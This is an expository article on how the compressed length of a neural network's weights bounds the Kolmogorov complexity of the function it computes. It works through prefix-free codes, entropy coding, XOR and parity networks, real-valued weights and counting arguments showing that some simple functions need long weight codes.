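# How the code length of a network's weights bounds the Kolmogorov complexity of its function

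## What are a weight code and the Kolmogorov complexity of a function?

The Kolmogorov complexity of a function is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that computes it. Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently developed the underlying idea in the 1960s as a way to measure how much information a single object contains without assuming anything about probabilities. A compressed file of a neural network's weights, the numbers set by training, can be combined with a fixed program that unpacks the weights and runs the network. Together they form a program that computes the network's function, so their total length is an upper limit on the function's Kolmogorov complexity. How tight this limit is, and whether a simple function must have a short weight file, are harder questions that depend on some definitions.

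### Networks at finite precision

A network consists of an architecture and a set of weights. The architecture is fixed and specifies the number of layers, their widths and the operations they perform. A typical layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function called the activation.

Theorists often treat weights as real numbers, and one real number can hold infinitely many bits. Computers instead use a finite set of machine numbers. A floating-point number has one sign bit, some bits for the exponent and some for the digits, called the mantissa (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2026, *Expressive Power of Floating-Point Neural Networks with Arbitrary Reduction Orders*). The common 16-bit format float16 has 5 exponent bits and 10 mantissa bits, while bfloat16 has 8 and 7. A network with n weights in either format has at most 2¹⁶ⁿ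 possible weight settings, and its inputs and outputs are also strings of bits. According to *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (2025), floating-point networks with a suitable activation can still exactly represent every function from floating-point inputs between −1 and 1 to floating-point outputs.

Floating-point addition rounds after every step, so (a + b) + c and a + (b + c) can differ in their last bits. Park and colleagues therefore include in a network's definition the order in which it adds up its products and a particular implementation of its activation. Once those are fixed, each input string has exactly one output string, and we can ask for the shortest program that computes the same function.

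### The shortest program

The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that prints x and stops. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) uses a run of 10,000 ones as its example of a simple string. A program that prints this string needs a short loop and the number 10,000, which takes 14 bits to write.

Suppose we toss a coin 10,000 times and record the results. A program can always print the string by quoting it in full, which takes slightly more than 10,000 bits, and it is very unlikely that a much shorter program exists. This is because there are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ programs shorter than n − k bits, and each program prints at most one string. So fewer than one string in 2ᵏ has a program more than k bits shorter than the string itself. The chance that 10,000 coin tosses compress by more than 20 bits is below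 one in a million.

For a function f, K(f) is the length of the shortest program that, given any input x, outputs f(x). In the formal definition that Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) give in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, a single program must be right on every input, and K(f) is infinite if no such program exists. Functions, like strings, differ in how much they can be compressed. A function that reads 20 bits and returns one has a complete table of 2²⁰ entries, or 1,048,576 bits. If it returns 1 when the number of ones in the input is odd, a program of a line or two can compute it. A function whose table comes from coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than a million bits. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, similarly treat a small circuit for a function as a compressed form of its table that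 can return any single entry.

K does not depend on running time. The shortest program for a function may be extremely slow, and a network that computes the function in milliseconds does not lower its K by being fast.

### Does the programming language matter?

The Kolmogorov complexity K of an object depends on the programming language, but the invariance theorem states that for any two general-purpose languages, the two versions of K differ by at most a constant C that is the same for every object. Grünwald and Vitányi prove this with a compiler. If the shortest Java program for x has 5,000 bits, a Java compiler written in LISP can take those bits and produce x. The LISP version of K is therefore at most 5,000 bits plus the length of the compiler, which is the same for every x. The same argument with the languages swapped gives the bound in the other direction. Shaw and colleagues note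 that the theorem also holds for functions.

The constant that comes from the choice of language can be large. *Two-Dimensional Kolmogorov Complexity and Validation of the Coding Theorem Method by Compressibility* (2012) warns that it may outweigh everything else when the strings are short. Likewise, ten network weights in a 16-bit format occupy 160 bits, far less than any program that could run the network, so K is almost uninformative at that scale. With a billion weights, the choice of language hardly matters.

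### Why nobody can compute K

No algorithm can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. The proof formalizes Berry's paradox, which concerns "the smallest number that cannot be described by twenty syllables or less". That phrase describes the number in only nineteen syllables, by the count in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025).

No program can compute K. Suppose one did. We could then build a second program around it that goes through all strings in order and prints the first one with K(x) of at least m. The second program consists of a fixed text, say 5,000 bits long, plus the number m, for which Grünwald and Vitányi allow about 2 log₂ m bits. If m is 10,000, the whole program is roughly 5,027 bits long. But it prints a string that no program shorter than 10,000 bits can print, which is a contradiction.

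The length of any program that prints x is an upper bound on K(x). For example, x can be compressed with gzip, and the combined length of the compressed file and the unpacker is such a bound. In principle, an algorithm can run all programs in parallel and record the length of the shortest one that has printed x so far. This record never increases and eventually reaches K(x), so K is called upper semicomputable, a term used, for instance, in *A Geometric Coding Theorem* (2026). There is no general way to tell when the record has reached K(x), because a shorter program may still be running.

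Blind search has a further problem for functions, because a candidate program has to be checked against f on every input. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels at 8 bits per colour value takes up 1,204,224 bits, so a classifier for such images has 2 to the power 1,204,224 possible inputs, which is too many to test. Useful upper bounds on K(f) come instead from programs that are correct by construction, such as one that decompresses a losslessly compressed set of weights and runs the network.

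### Codes that mark their own end

A stored network is a long row of numbers, and the decoder must be able to tell where one stops and the next starts. Bédard illustrates the problem with four symbols. If A is 10, B is 110, C is 1 and D is 0, then the string 110 could mean B, CA or CCD. If A is instead 0, B is 10, C is 110 and D is 111, then 0111010110 can only mean ADABC. This second code is prefix-free, meaning that no codeword is the start of another, so the decoder can split the stream as it reads, without separators.

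A prefix-free code can have only a limited number of short codewords, because the sum of 2^(−length) over all codewords cannot exceed 1 (Kraft's inequality). For the code above, the sum is already 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1, so shortening one symbol's codeword would require lengthening another's.

The standard definition of K applies the same rule to programs, so no complete program can be the beginning of another. We can then join programs and data end to end and still separate them. Grünwald and Vitányi give a simple scheme that stores any n-bit string in about n + 2 log₂ n bits, including a marker for its length. For a billion bits of weights, the marker adds about 60 bits.

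### From weights to a weight code

A weight code is a decodable binary description of a network's weights, and its code length is the number of bits in that description. The interpreter is the program that decodes the weights and runs the network on an input. A simple weight code takes three steps, which the four codewords above are enough to illustrate on a made-up network of 1,000 weights.

1. *Quantise.* Round every weight to the nearest point on a coarse grid, here the multiples of 0.1. Suppose that 500 weights land on 0, 250 on 0.1, 125 on −0.1 and 125 on 0.2.
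2. *Entropy-code.* Give frequent values short codewords: 0 for the value 0, 10 for 0.1, 110 and 111 for the other two. The weights now take 500 + 500 + 375 + 375 = 1,750 bits. A fixed two bits per weight would cost 2,000, and float16 would cost 16,000.
3. *Add a header.* The decoder needs the grid spacing, the list of codewords and the shape of each layer. These count towards the code length too.

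The average of 1.75 bits per weight equals the entropy of the rounded values, which is the sum of p log₂(1/p) over all values, where p is the fraction of weights with that value. No uniquely decodable code with one codeword per value can have a lower average. The entropy is harder to reach when these fractions are not powers of two. *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning* (Hurwitz, Raff and Nicholas, 2026) describes the two classic coding methods. Huffman coding gives each symbol a codeword with a whole number of bits. Arithmetic coding encodes the entire sequence as one long number, which avoids most of the loss from rounding codeword lengths to whole bits.

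Entropy coding shrinks real networks even without rounding the weights first. In *Approaching Shannon Bound with Lossless LLM Weight Compression*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured language models with 1.5 to 405 billion weights and found that weights stored in bfloat16 have an entropy of about 11 to 12 bits, not 16. Their lossless coder came within 0.01 to 0.1 bits per weight of the entropy across formats. They also describe this entropy as the minimum for any lossless encoding, which is too strong. They computed it from how often each value occurs in a matrix, so it limits only codes that ignore how the weights relate to one another. For example, a matrix that a pseudo-random generator filled from a short seed would have high entropy, but the generator and the seed would reproduce it in a few thousand bits. The ideal code for a given weight setting is the shortest program that outputs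 it, which no algorithm can find in general because K is uncomputable.

Practical weight codes are more elaborate than the toy example but follow the same plan. *EntroPack* (Zhang, Duan and Chen, 2026) rescales each row of a weight matrix, rounds the weights in blocks of eight to the points of a regular eight-dimensional grid, estimates how often each grid coordinate occurs, and entropy-codes the result. The stored size includes the probability tables, the row scales and the data needed to start the decoder at various points in the file. On the image generator Z-Image-Turbo, with a target of 4 bits per weight, the method had about 24% lower relative weight error than NF4, a standard four-bit format, and took less space. Because rounding changes the weights, the file describes a slightly different network from the trained one.

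### Which function?

Whether the rounded network computes the same function depends on what counts as the function. The strictest choice is the exact numerical output, which rounding the weights will nearly always change. Changing the machine can change it too. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran a 7-billion-weight reasoning model with fixed weights on 12 combinations of graphics card, number of cards and batch size (how many prompts the system handles at once). The model always picked its most probable next token, so in theory its output should have been the same on every set-up. In bfloat16, its accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the 12 set-ups. In float32, the standard deviation was zero. If the function is the exact output, the interpreter has to specify the order of additions,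 because that order affects rounding errors.

A looser choice is the smallest K(g) among all functions g whose outputs stay within some tolerance ε of f's on every input. The usual definition of K for functions with real-valued outputs, found in Shaw and colleagues and in *Thermodynamic costs of Turing Machines* (2019), instead requires one program that can approximate f to any requested precision. With a fixed tolerance, the program can ignore details of f smaller than ε.

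Often only the network's decision matters, such as the top class for an image or the next token for a text. Adding one instruction to the program for f, "return the position of the largest output", gives the decisions, so their Kolmogorov complexity is at most a constant above K(f). It can also be much lower than K(f). For example, suppose a classifier with a million weights gives "cat" the highest score on every input, by margins that depend on all the weights. Describing its exact outputs may take nearly all the bits in the weights, but a short program that always prints "cat" reproduces its decisions.

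If the top score always leads by more than 2ε, any function within ε of f makes the same decisions as f. With smaller leads, tiny errors can change the answer. Yuan and colleagues show two runs of a model that diverge at a single token. In one run, "know" leads "have" by 49.75% to 43.91%, and in the other, "have" leads "know" by 46.65% to 46.64%.

The slack of a weight code is the number of bits by which its length exceeds K(f). The same file can have modest slack if f means the network's exact outputs and enormous slack if f means its decisions, as with the cat classifier, so we can't say how loose the bound is until we specify f. Once we do, we can ask precisely whether a short weight code implies a simple function, and whether a simple function implies a short weight code.

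## Why does a short weight code guarantee a short program?

A short weight code guarantees a short program because the code already makes up most of one. Suppose that a weight code of L bits describes the weights of a network that computes the function f. We can assemble a program for f from five parts:

1. a decoder, which turns the weight code back into weights (d bits);
2. a runner, which applies a network with given weights to an input (r bits);
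3. a description of the architecture (a bits);
4. a marker for the point where the weight code ends (m bits);
5. the weight code itself (L bits).

The decoder and the runner together form the interpreter. Given an input x, the program reads the architecture and the marker, decodes the L bits that follow, runs the network on x and prints the output. That output is f(x) for every x, so the shortest program for f cannot be longer than this one:

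K(f) ≤ L + a + m + d + r.

This is the one-way bound, and d + r does not depend on f because the interpreter is the same for every network. Pinon, Jungers and Delvenne (2022), in *PAC-learning gains of Turing machines over circuits and neural networks*, state that the shortest program for a function is at most a constant longer than its shortest description as a logic circuit or floating-point network. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, writes out such a program for looped networks, which apply the same weights repeatedly. The program consists of a constant-size simulator, the layer sizes and a list of the non-zero weights.

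The architecture usually adds few bits to the program, because the depth and widths of a layered network are just a few whole numbers. An irregular wiring diagram takes more bits. The encoding that Pinon and colleagues use for a circuit with S nodes takes on the order of S log S bits, since it lists the inputs to each node.

### A case of a general rule

If a program g computes a string g(x) from a string x, the complexity of g(x) is at most the complexity of x plus a constant. The one-way bound is a case of this rule, which Shen (2015) proves in *Around Kolmogorov complexity*. A fixed piece of code can unpack the shortest description of x and then apply g, so this code followed by that description is a description of g(x). The length of the added code depends on g but not on x. Shen builds a universal decompressor in the same way and compares it to a self-extracting archive, which combines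 a compressed file and its unpacker in one executable. A weight file attached to the script that runs the model is an archive of this kind.

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* lists the rule for prefix-free programs as K(g(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(g), up to a constant, so a transformation adds at most its own complexity. Here x is the weights and architecture, and g turns them into a program for f. So K(f) is at most the length of the ideal code for the weights plus a constant.

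The rule doesn't hold in reverse, because g can throw information away. If g counts the ones in a string of a million bits, the result is a number of at most 20 bits, however complicated the string is.

Shaw and colleagues derive the one-way bound from probabilities instead. A prefix-free weight code with a codeword of ℓ bits for some weight setting gives that setting the probability 2^(−ℓ), and by Kraft's inequality these probabilities add up to at most 1. Many weight settings may compute the same function f, and p(f) is the largest of their probabilities. The values of p(f) also add up to at most 1, so p is a probability assignment over functions. The coding theorem, a standard result of algorithmic information theory, then gives K(f) ≤ −log₂ p(f) plus a constant. Since −log₂ p(f) is the length of the shortest codeword among the weight settings that compute f, a single short codeword is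 enough to make the bound small.

### What the extra parts cost

The simple end marker from the last section costs about 60 bits for a weight code of a billion bits. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, use a shorter marker, the Elias delta code for whole numbers. It takes

⌊log₂ L⌋ + 2⌊log₂(⌊log₂ L⌋ + 1)⌋ + 1 bits,

which is 38 bits for a billion-bit code. Some codes need no marker at all. If every weight takes exactly two bits, the architecture fixes the number of weights and therefore the end of the code.

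The decoder also needs the tables behind an entropy code. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, give an itemised bill for n weights that take V different values with entropy H:

- at most ⌈nH⌉ + 2 bits for the weights themselves, with arithmetic coding;
- 16V bits for the list of values;
- V⌈log₂ n⌉ bits for how often each value occurs.

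The made-up network from the last section has 1,000 weights, four values and an entropy of 1.75 bits. Its total is 1,752 + 64 + 40 = 1,856 bits. The total must also include any other choice that the decoder has to reproduce. For example, if a researcher tries 16 compression settings and keeps the best one, recording that choice takes 4 bits.

*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) bounds a model's complexity by its stored file size plus constant terms, such as the size of the Python script that loads and runs it. It estimates that a compiler from one programming language to another would typically take kilobytes at most. Eight billion weights at 4 bits each take 32 billion bits, so even a one-megabyte interpreter would add only 0.025%.

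### Taking the interpreter as given

We can also remove the constants from the bound by supplying the interpreter for free. The conditional complexity K(f | A) is the length of the shortest program for f on a machine that already has A. If A contains the decoder, the runner and the architecture, then

K(f | A) ≤ L + m,

up to a small constant for starting the interpreter. Shen proves that conditioning on a fixed A changes the complexity of any object by at most a constant that depends on A. That constant can be as large as the complexity of A itself.

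Lamb and colleagues give an extreme example by adapting Llama-Guard-3-8B, a language model that judges whether other models' outputs are safe. They train a few extra numbers and leave the model's own weights unchanged. In the smallest version, they train one number for each of the 32 layers and round it to 2 bits, for a total of 64 bits. Each layer also needs a 16-bit scale to turn the rounded value back into a weight, which adds 512 bits. If all layers share one scale, the whole description takes 64 + 16 = 80 bits, or 91 with the Elias delta marker.

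A working safety judge has a conditional complexity of about 91 bits. But A contains the frozen base model, whose 8 billion weights would take 128 billion bits at 16 bits each. The 91 bits measure how far the judge is from its base model and put no useful limit on K(f) itself.

The derivation allows any interpreter, including one that already stores a trained network. The weight code for that network could then be empty. The inequality would still hold, because the interpreter's length d + r would include the weights. To compare the code lengths of two networks, we therefore have to fix the interpreter before looking at either.

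### The bound for XOR

XOR takes two bits and returns 1 if exactly one of them is 1. A network can compute it with two hidden units that use the ReLU activation, which returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Each hidden unit adds the two inputs and a constant called its bias, which is 0 for the first unit and −1 for the second. The output is the first unit's value minus twice the second's.

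| Inputs | h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) | h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) | Output h₁ − 2h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The network has nine parameters: four hidden weights of 1, hidden biases of 0 and −1, output weights of 1 and −2, and an output bias of 0. They take only four different values, so a code with 2 bits per parameter takes 18 bits. Entropy coding would shorten this to 15 bits, since the value 1 occurs five times, but it needs a table that takes up more than the 3 bits saved. Elias delta codes for the number of layers (3) and their sizes (2, 2 and 1) take another 13 bits. The total is 31 bits, not counting the interpreter.

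The truth table of XOR is 0110, which is 4 bits long. In Python, `lambda a,b:a!=b` computes XOR in 15 characters, or 120 bits. An interpreter for ReLU networks is much longer. If it had 1,000 characters, the one-way bound would be K(XOR) ≤ 8,031 bits, which is true but useless. Only 16 functions map two bits to one bit, and each has a program made of its 4-bit table and a short lookup routine, so the choice of programming language affects program length more than the choice of function does.

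The bound becomes informative once the truth table is much longer than the interpreter. The same construction computes parity, the odd-or-even function of 20 bits from the last section, using 20 hidden units with biases 0, −1, −2, ..., −19 and output weights 1, −2, 2, −2, and so on. The network's 441 parameters take only 22 different values, so at 5 bits each they can be coded in 2,205 bits. Adding the same interpreter and a few dozen bits for the architecture and the list of values brings the total to a little over 10,000 bits. This is about a hundredth of the truth table's length, which proves that parity is among the rare simple functions, although a direct program of a line or two is shorter still.

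### A lossy code bounds a different function

The derivation assumes that the decoder returns the weights of the network that computes f. If we round or prune the weights before coding them, the bound holds instead for the function that the changed weights compute, which may be very different from f. For example, replacing every weight with zero gives an extremely short code for any network, but the code's length then bounds only the complexity of a constant function.

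Researchers who use code lengths to bound a network's error on new data face the same restriction. *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach* (2018) states that its guarantee covers the compressed classifier, not the original. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) counts the bits of the compressed model under a code fixed in advance, and its theorem holds whether or not a lossy step came first. *Compression based bound for non-compressed network* (2019) and *Compression Implies Generalization* (2021) later gave ways to extend such guarantees to the original network.

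There is no such extension for K(f), because a program for f has to be right on every input. An error rate is an average over typical inputs, so a few disagreements between the original and the compressed network hardly change it.

We can repair the bound by storing corrections. We can code the differences between the original and rounded weights, which makes the code lossless, or list the inputs on which the two functions disagree. For example, if a compressed network gets 100 of the 1,048,576 entries of a 20-bit function wrong, we can list those 100 inputs at 20 bits each and flip the network's answers on them. K(f) is then at most the compressed length plus 2,000 bits and the usual small terms.

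We can't recover an image classifier exactly by storing a compressed version with a list of the images on which the two differ. Even if they agree on 99% of test images, we don't know which images outside the test set they differ on. If they differed on 1% of all possible images, the list would be far too long to store.

*The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (2024) describes apparent complexity, a measure that has the same limitation. It is computed by smoothing and quantising the state of a system, then compressing the result with a program such as bzip2. The file size does not bound the complexity of the original state, and it depends on an arbitrary choice of how much to smooth.

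### The arithmetic has to be part of the program

The interpreter has to specify the order of additions, because the same weight file can give different functions when the order changes. For example, suppose a unit has the float16 weights 2048, 1 and −2048, and all three inputs are 1. Float16 cannot represent 2049, so 2048 + 1 rounds to 2048. If the unit adds from left to right, its output is (2048 + 1) − 2048 = 0. If it adds 2048 and −2048 first, its output is 1.

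The one-way bound holds for both functions, each with its own interpreter. The interpreters differ only in the order in which they add, so the functions' complexities differ by at most a small constant. If the order varies from run to run, as it can on parallel hardware, the network doesn't compute a single function f, so the bound doesn't apply.

A program can also run the network without rounding. Musat restricts the weights to a fixed grid but does all the intermediate calculations exactly, with fractions of any length. This is slow, but K does not depend on running time. The XOR and parity networks need no rounding, because all their intermediate results are small whole numbers that float16 represents exactly.

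### The weights need a finite description

The bound depends on the number of bits in the weights, not the number of weights. This matters once weights can have unlimited precision. He and Papakonstantinou (2022), in *Deep Neural Networks*, show how to store a truth table in the digits of a network's weights. Any function of 20 bits has a table with 2²⁰ entries, which we can cut into 1,024 blocks of 1,024 bits and store as 1,024 whole numbers. The network uses the first ten input bits to select one of these numbers, then strips off the number's binary digits one at a time until it reaches the position given by the other ten input bits.

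For n input bits, this takes on the order of 2^(n/2) units, each with a fixed number of connections. Most functions need on the order of 2ⁿ/n gates in an ordinary logic circuit, as Claude Shannon proved in 1949. At 20 bits, that is roughly 1,000 units compared with 50,000 gates. But the 1,024 stored numbers contain 1,048,576 bits in total, exactly as many as the table. Papakonstantinou and He therefore propose measuring a network's size by the total number of bits in the numerators and denominators of its weights. By that measure, some functions of n bits need a size above 2ⁿ⁻¹/n, and the apparent advantage over logic circuits disappears.

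A looped network can store a string of bits b₁, b₂, b₃ and so on in a single weight q between 0 and 1. In base 4, q has the digit 3 for every 1 in the string and the digit 1 for every 0, so the bits 1, 0, 1 become 3/4 + 1/16 + 3/64 = 55/64. Let σ be the activation that returns 0 for negative inputs, 1 for inputs above 1, and the input itself in between. Then σ(4q − 2) is exactly the first bit. In the example, 4q − 2 = 1.4375, so σ gives 1. Replacing q by 4q − 2b₁ − 1 deletes the first digit and leaves 7/16, which stores the remaining bits 0 and 1. Repeating these two operations reads out the whole string. The base 4 encoding leaves gaps between the possible values of q, so a continuous activation can distinguish a first bit of 0 from a first bit of 1 without error.

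A small looped network can store any truth table in one rational weight. Its number of parameters stays the same while K(f) can grow without limit, so the parameter count alone does not bound K(f). The code length still bounds K(f) from above, because the code for that weight grows with the table.

A real-valued weight can have infinitely many digits that follow no rule. Suppose the nth bit of the weight is 1 if the nth computer program eventually halts and 0 if it doesn't. Given a string of n symbols, the network reads out the nth bit and so decides whether program n halts. No program can do this for every n, so K(f) is infinite. The weight has no finite code, so the bound does not apply.

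### How the power of a network grows with its weights

*Computational Power of Neural Networks* (Balcázar, Gavaldà and Siegelmann, 1997) determines how much computing power a network gains from the information in its weights. It studies recurrent networks, which contain loops, with a fixed number of units and the activation σ. With whole-number weights, such a network can do no more than a machine with a fixed, finite memory. With rational weights, it can compute exactly what ordinary computers can. With arbitrary real weights, it can decide any yes-or-no question about strings, given exponential time.

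The networks with real weights decide exactly the class P/poly in polynomial time, that is, in a number of steps bounded by a power of the input length n. P/poly contains the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time with the help of an advice string, a text of polynomial length that may depend on n but not on the input itself. The advice strings can be anything, including a sequence that no program could produce. The digits of the weights serve as the advice.

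To study the cases between rational and arbitrary real weights, Balcázar and colleagues defined a version of Kolmogorov complexity for real numbers. It measures how many bits we need to generate the first n digits of a weight in polynomial time, given n. When a constant number of bits is enough, as for every rational number, networks running in polynomial time decide exactly the problems that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time. When the number of bits grows like log n, they decide the problems solvable in polynomial time with advice of logarithmic length, and with no restriction they decide the problems in P/poly. Their hierarchy theorem shows that there are infinitely many distinct levels in between, and that networks solve strictly more problems in polynomial time when their weights may carry sufficiently more information.

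The proof is a compression argument. We spread the bits of an infinite random sequence out among zeros, so that the first n digits of the padded sequence contain only as much information as the richer class allows. A network of the richer class can store this padded sequence in a weight and answer questions about its digits. If a network of the poorer class could answer the same questions, we could run it to regenerate the random bits from a shorter description, which is impossible for a random sequence.

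Cabessa and Strozecki (2023), in *Refined Kolmogorov Complexity of Analog, Evolving and Stochastic Recurrent Neural Networks*, rederived the hierarchy with a more general method. They extended it to networks whose weights change over time and to networks that make random choices with real-valued probabilities.

The one-way bound can still hold when the weights have infinite expansions. Suppose that a program of p bits can generate the digits of all the weights, as programs can for π or √2. Balcázar and colleagues use the fact that only a number of leading digits proportional to t can affect the result of a computation of t steps. An ordinary program can therefore try t = 1, 2, 3 and so on, each time calculating the weights to the necessary number of digits and simulating the network for t steps, until the network produces an output. This gives K(f) ≤ p plus a constant. The bound requires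 a finite description of the weights, and finite precision is the usual way to get one.

Trained networks meet this condition because computers store their weights in finite formats. A physical device with continuous weights would probably be no exception. Cabessa and Strozecki cite results showing that noise in the units reduces the computational power of such networks to that of a machine with finite memory, or less.

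## Does every simple function have some short weight code?

Yes, if any program that prints the weights counts as a weight code. Whenever an architecture can compute a function, one of its weight settings has a description about as short as the function's shortest program. But if we must fix one decodable format before we know the function, some functions with very short programs need enormous weight files. Both results concern the best weight setting for a function, and training often ends at a different one that takes more bits to encode.

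### Searching for the weights

Suppose that f takes inputs of n bits, that an architecture A stores its weights at a fixed precision, and that at least one weight setting of A computes f. The following program prints such a setting:

1. Go through all weight settings of A in a fixed order.
2. For each setting, run the network on all 2ⁿ inputs and compare its outputs with those of the shortest program for f.
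3. Print the first setting that agrees with f on every input, and stop.

The program always stops, because there are finitely many settings and inputs and at least one setting works. It consists of the shortest program for f, a description of A (including its number format and order of additions) and a search loop that is the same for every function. If w is the setting it prints, then

K(w) ≤ K(f) + K(A) + a constant.

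The one-way bound gives K(f) ≤ K(w) + K(A) plus a constant, so the shortest program for f is longer than the ideal code for w by at most K(A) plus a constant. K(A) is small for an ordinary layered network.

We can carry out this search for the XOR network from the last section. Its nine parameters take the values 0, 1, −1 and −2, so there are 4⁹ = 262,144 settings to try on four inputs each. We try the values in that order and list the first hidden unit's weights and bias, then the second's, then the output weights and bias, with the last parameter changing fastest. The search rejects every setting with a zero among the four hidden weights, because none of these can compute XOR. It stops at the 83,357th setting, which is the network we built by hand.

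The argument also works if we define the function more loosely. If only the network's decisions matter, step 2 can compare decisions, and K(f) becomes the complexity of the decisions. But the argument needs a finite set of inputs. A looped network accepts inputs of any length, so step 2 would never finish, and no general method can decide whether two such networks agree on every input.

### Why no practical coder can use the search

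The search takes far too long for all but the smallest networks. The parity network for 20 bits has 441 parameters with 22 possible values each, which gives about 10⁵⁹² settings. A real network has billions of parameters, and the search would have to run each candidate on every possible input.

Even with unlimited time, the result would be of little use for storage. The compressed file would contain the shortest program for f, and the decoder would run that program many times to recover the weights, but anyone who had the program could compute f directly. A practical coder starts with trained weights and no short program for the function they compute.

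We can also count the search's running time. Goldberg and colleagues describe a measure due to Leonid Levin, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length and takes the smallest total over all programs. A search that stops at the i-th setting runs for at least i steps, so its running time adds at least log₂ i bits. But we could store i itself in about log₂ i bits, and a decoder could convert it to weights almost at once. By Levin's measure, then, searching is no better than storing i. For XOR, i takes 17 bits, one fewer than the plain code of 2 bits per parameter.

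Goldberg and colleagues survey two problems that capture the coder's task of spotting short descriptions. In the Minimum Circuit Size Problem, we are given a truth table and a number s and must decide whether a circuit with at most s gates computes the table. In MINKT, we must decide whether some program of at most s bits prints a given string within t steps. Checking a proposed program is easy, because we can run it for t steps. But if secure one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute and hard to invert, which cryptography relies on), no polynomial-time algorithm solves MINKT.

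The weight matrix from a pseudo-random generator in the first section shows the connection. An algorithm that could always recognise when such a matrix has a short, fast program could distinguish the generator's output from random noise, which is impossible if the generator is secure. A compressor must also find that program.

### Why every fixed code fails for some simple function

Now suppose we choose a weight code in advance, along with a decoder that always finishes. The code may cover many architectures, with each codeword specifying which one it uses. Each codeword describes one network, and a counting argument shows that some functions have only long codewords.

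A function that takes n bits and returns one bit has a truth table of 2ⁿ bits, so there are 2^(2ⁿ) such functions. The number of bit strings shorter than 2ⁿ bits is

1 + 2 + 4 + ... + 2^(2ⁿ − 1) = 2^(2ⁿ) − 1,

which is one less than the number of functions. At least one function therefore has no weight code shorter than 2ⁿ bits. For n = 2 there are 16 functions and only 15 strings shorter than 4 bits. For n = 20, some function needs at least 1,048,576 bits.

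Most functions are nearly this hard, but most functions also have no short program, so they don't contradict the converse. We need a function that is hard for the weight code and easy to describe. One choice is the first hard function in alphabetical order of truth tables. The following program computes it for an input x of n bits:

1. Go through the truth tables of all functions of n bits in alphabetical order.
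2. For each function, decode every string shorter than 2ⁿ bits and check whether the resulting network computes it.
3. At the first function that no such string describes, look up the entry for x in its table and print it.

By the counting argument, step 3 always finds a function. The program's text is the same for every n, and writing down n takes about log₂ n bits, or 9 bits for n = 20 with the Elias delta code. Suppose the interpreter takes 8,000 bits, as in the XOR example, and the rest of the program takes 2,000. Then K(f) is at most 10,009 bits for the hard function of 20 input bits, while every weight code for it has at least 1,048,576 bits, so the slack is more than a million bits. For n = 30 the program has the same length, but every weight code has at least 2³⁰ bits, or 134 megabytes.

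The construction resembles the proof that K is uncomputable, which reaches a contradiction by having a short program print a string that no short program can print. There is no contradiction here, because the program above isn't a codeword of the weight code. The decoder turns strings into networks and can't run arbitrary programs.

If the architecture can compute the hard function f, a program of little more than 10,000 bits can still find f, search for weights that compute it, and print them. So the weights have a short ideal code, even though their codeword in the fixed format is more than a million bits long.

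Giving the hard function a short codeword of its own doesn't repair the fixed code, because the counting argument applies to the new fixed code as well. Some other function becomes the first hard one, and its program is longer only by the text that describes the repair. If we instead let any program that prints weights serve as a codeword, step 2 could run forever, because some programs never stop and no algorithm can identify all of them. If we impose a time limit on the programs, step 2 always finishes, and the argument produces another simple function with no short codeword.

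The network from the last section that keeps a truth table in the digits of its weights needs 2ⁿ bits for the table and comparatively few for everything else. With a well-chosen format, the worst-case code length is therefore close to the lower bound of 2ⁿ bits.

### Programs compared with circuits and unshared networks

Pinon and colleagues apply the counting argument to neural networks and ask how much the gap shrinks when programs have to run quickly. In their framework, an interpreter is a machine that takes a description and an input and returns one bit. The description length of a function under an interpreter is the length of the shortest string that makes the interpreter correct on all n-bit inputs. They compare four interpreters:

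- a universal Turing machine, which can run any program, so the description length is K(f) up to a constant;
- a universal Turing machine that stops after about n^c steps, for a chosen number c;
- a circuit interpreter, which reads a list of AND, OR and NOT gates and their connections;
- a network interpreter, which reads a list of floating-point operations and their connections.

The networks are "unshared", meaning they don't reuse one set of weights in many places as convolutional and recurrent networks do. The formal definition lets one stored constant feed several operations, but the description has to list every operation separately, whereas a program can write an operation once and repeat it in a loop.

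Circuits and unshared networks give the same results up to a constant factor. A few floating-point operations can imitate any logic gate, and a circuit of fixed size can carry out any floating-point operation, because each operation acts on a fixed number of bits. Pinon and colleagues therefore prove their theorems for circuits and transfer them to networks.

Without a time limit, the ratio of circuit description length to program length grows at least as fast as 2ⁿ. The proof uses the first hard function in a fixed order, as above. The program reads n from the input, so its length doesn't depend on n.

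They also translate the gap into the number of examples needed for learning. Suppose a learner receives labelled examples and returns the function with the shortest description that fits them all. For a suitably chosen function, the number of examples needed stays below a constant for every n if descriptions are programs, but grows at least in proportion to 2ⁿ/n if they are circuits. The factor 1/n appears because a circuit can memorise m examples with a number of gates proportional to m. Until m is of order 2ⁿ/n, the learner can find a memorising circuit that is too small to be approximately right about the remaining inputs.

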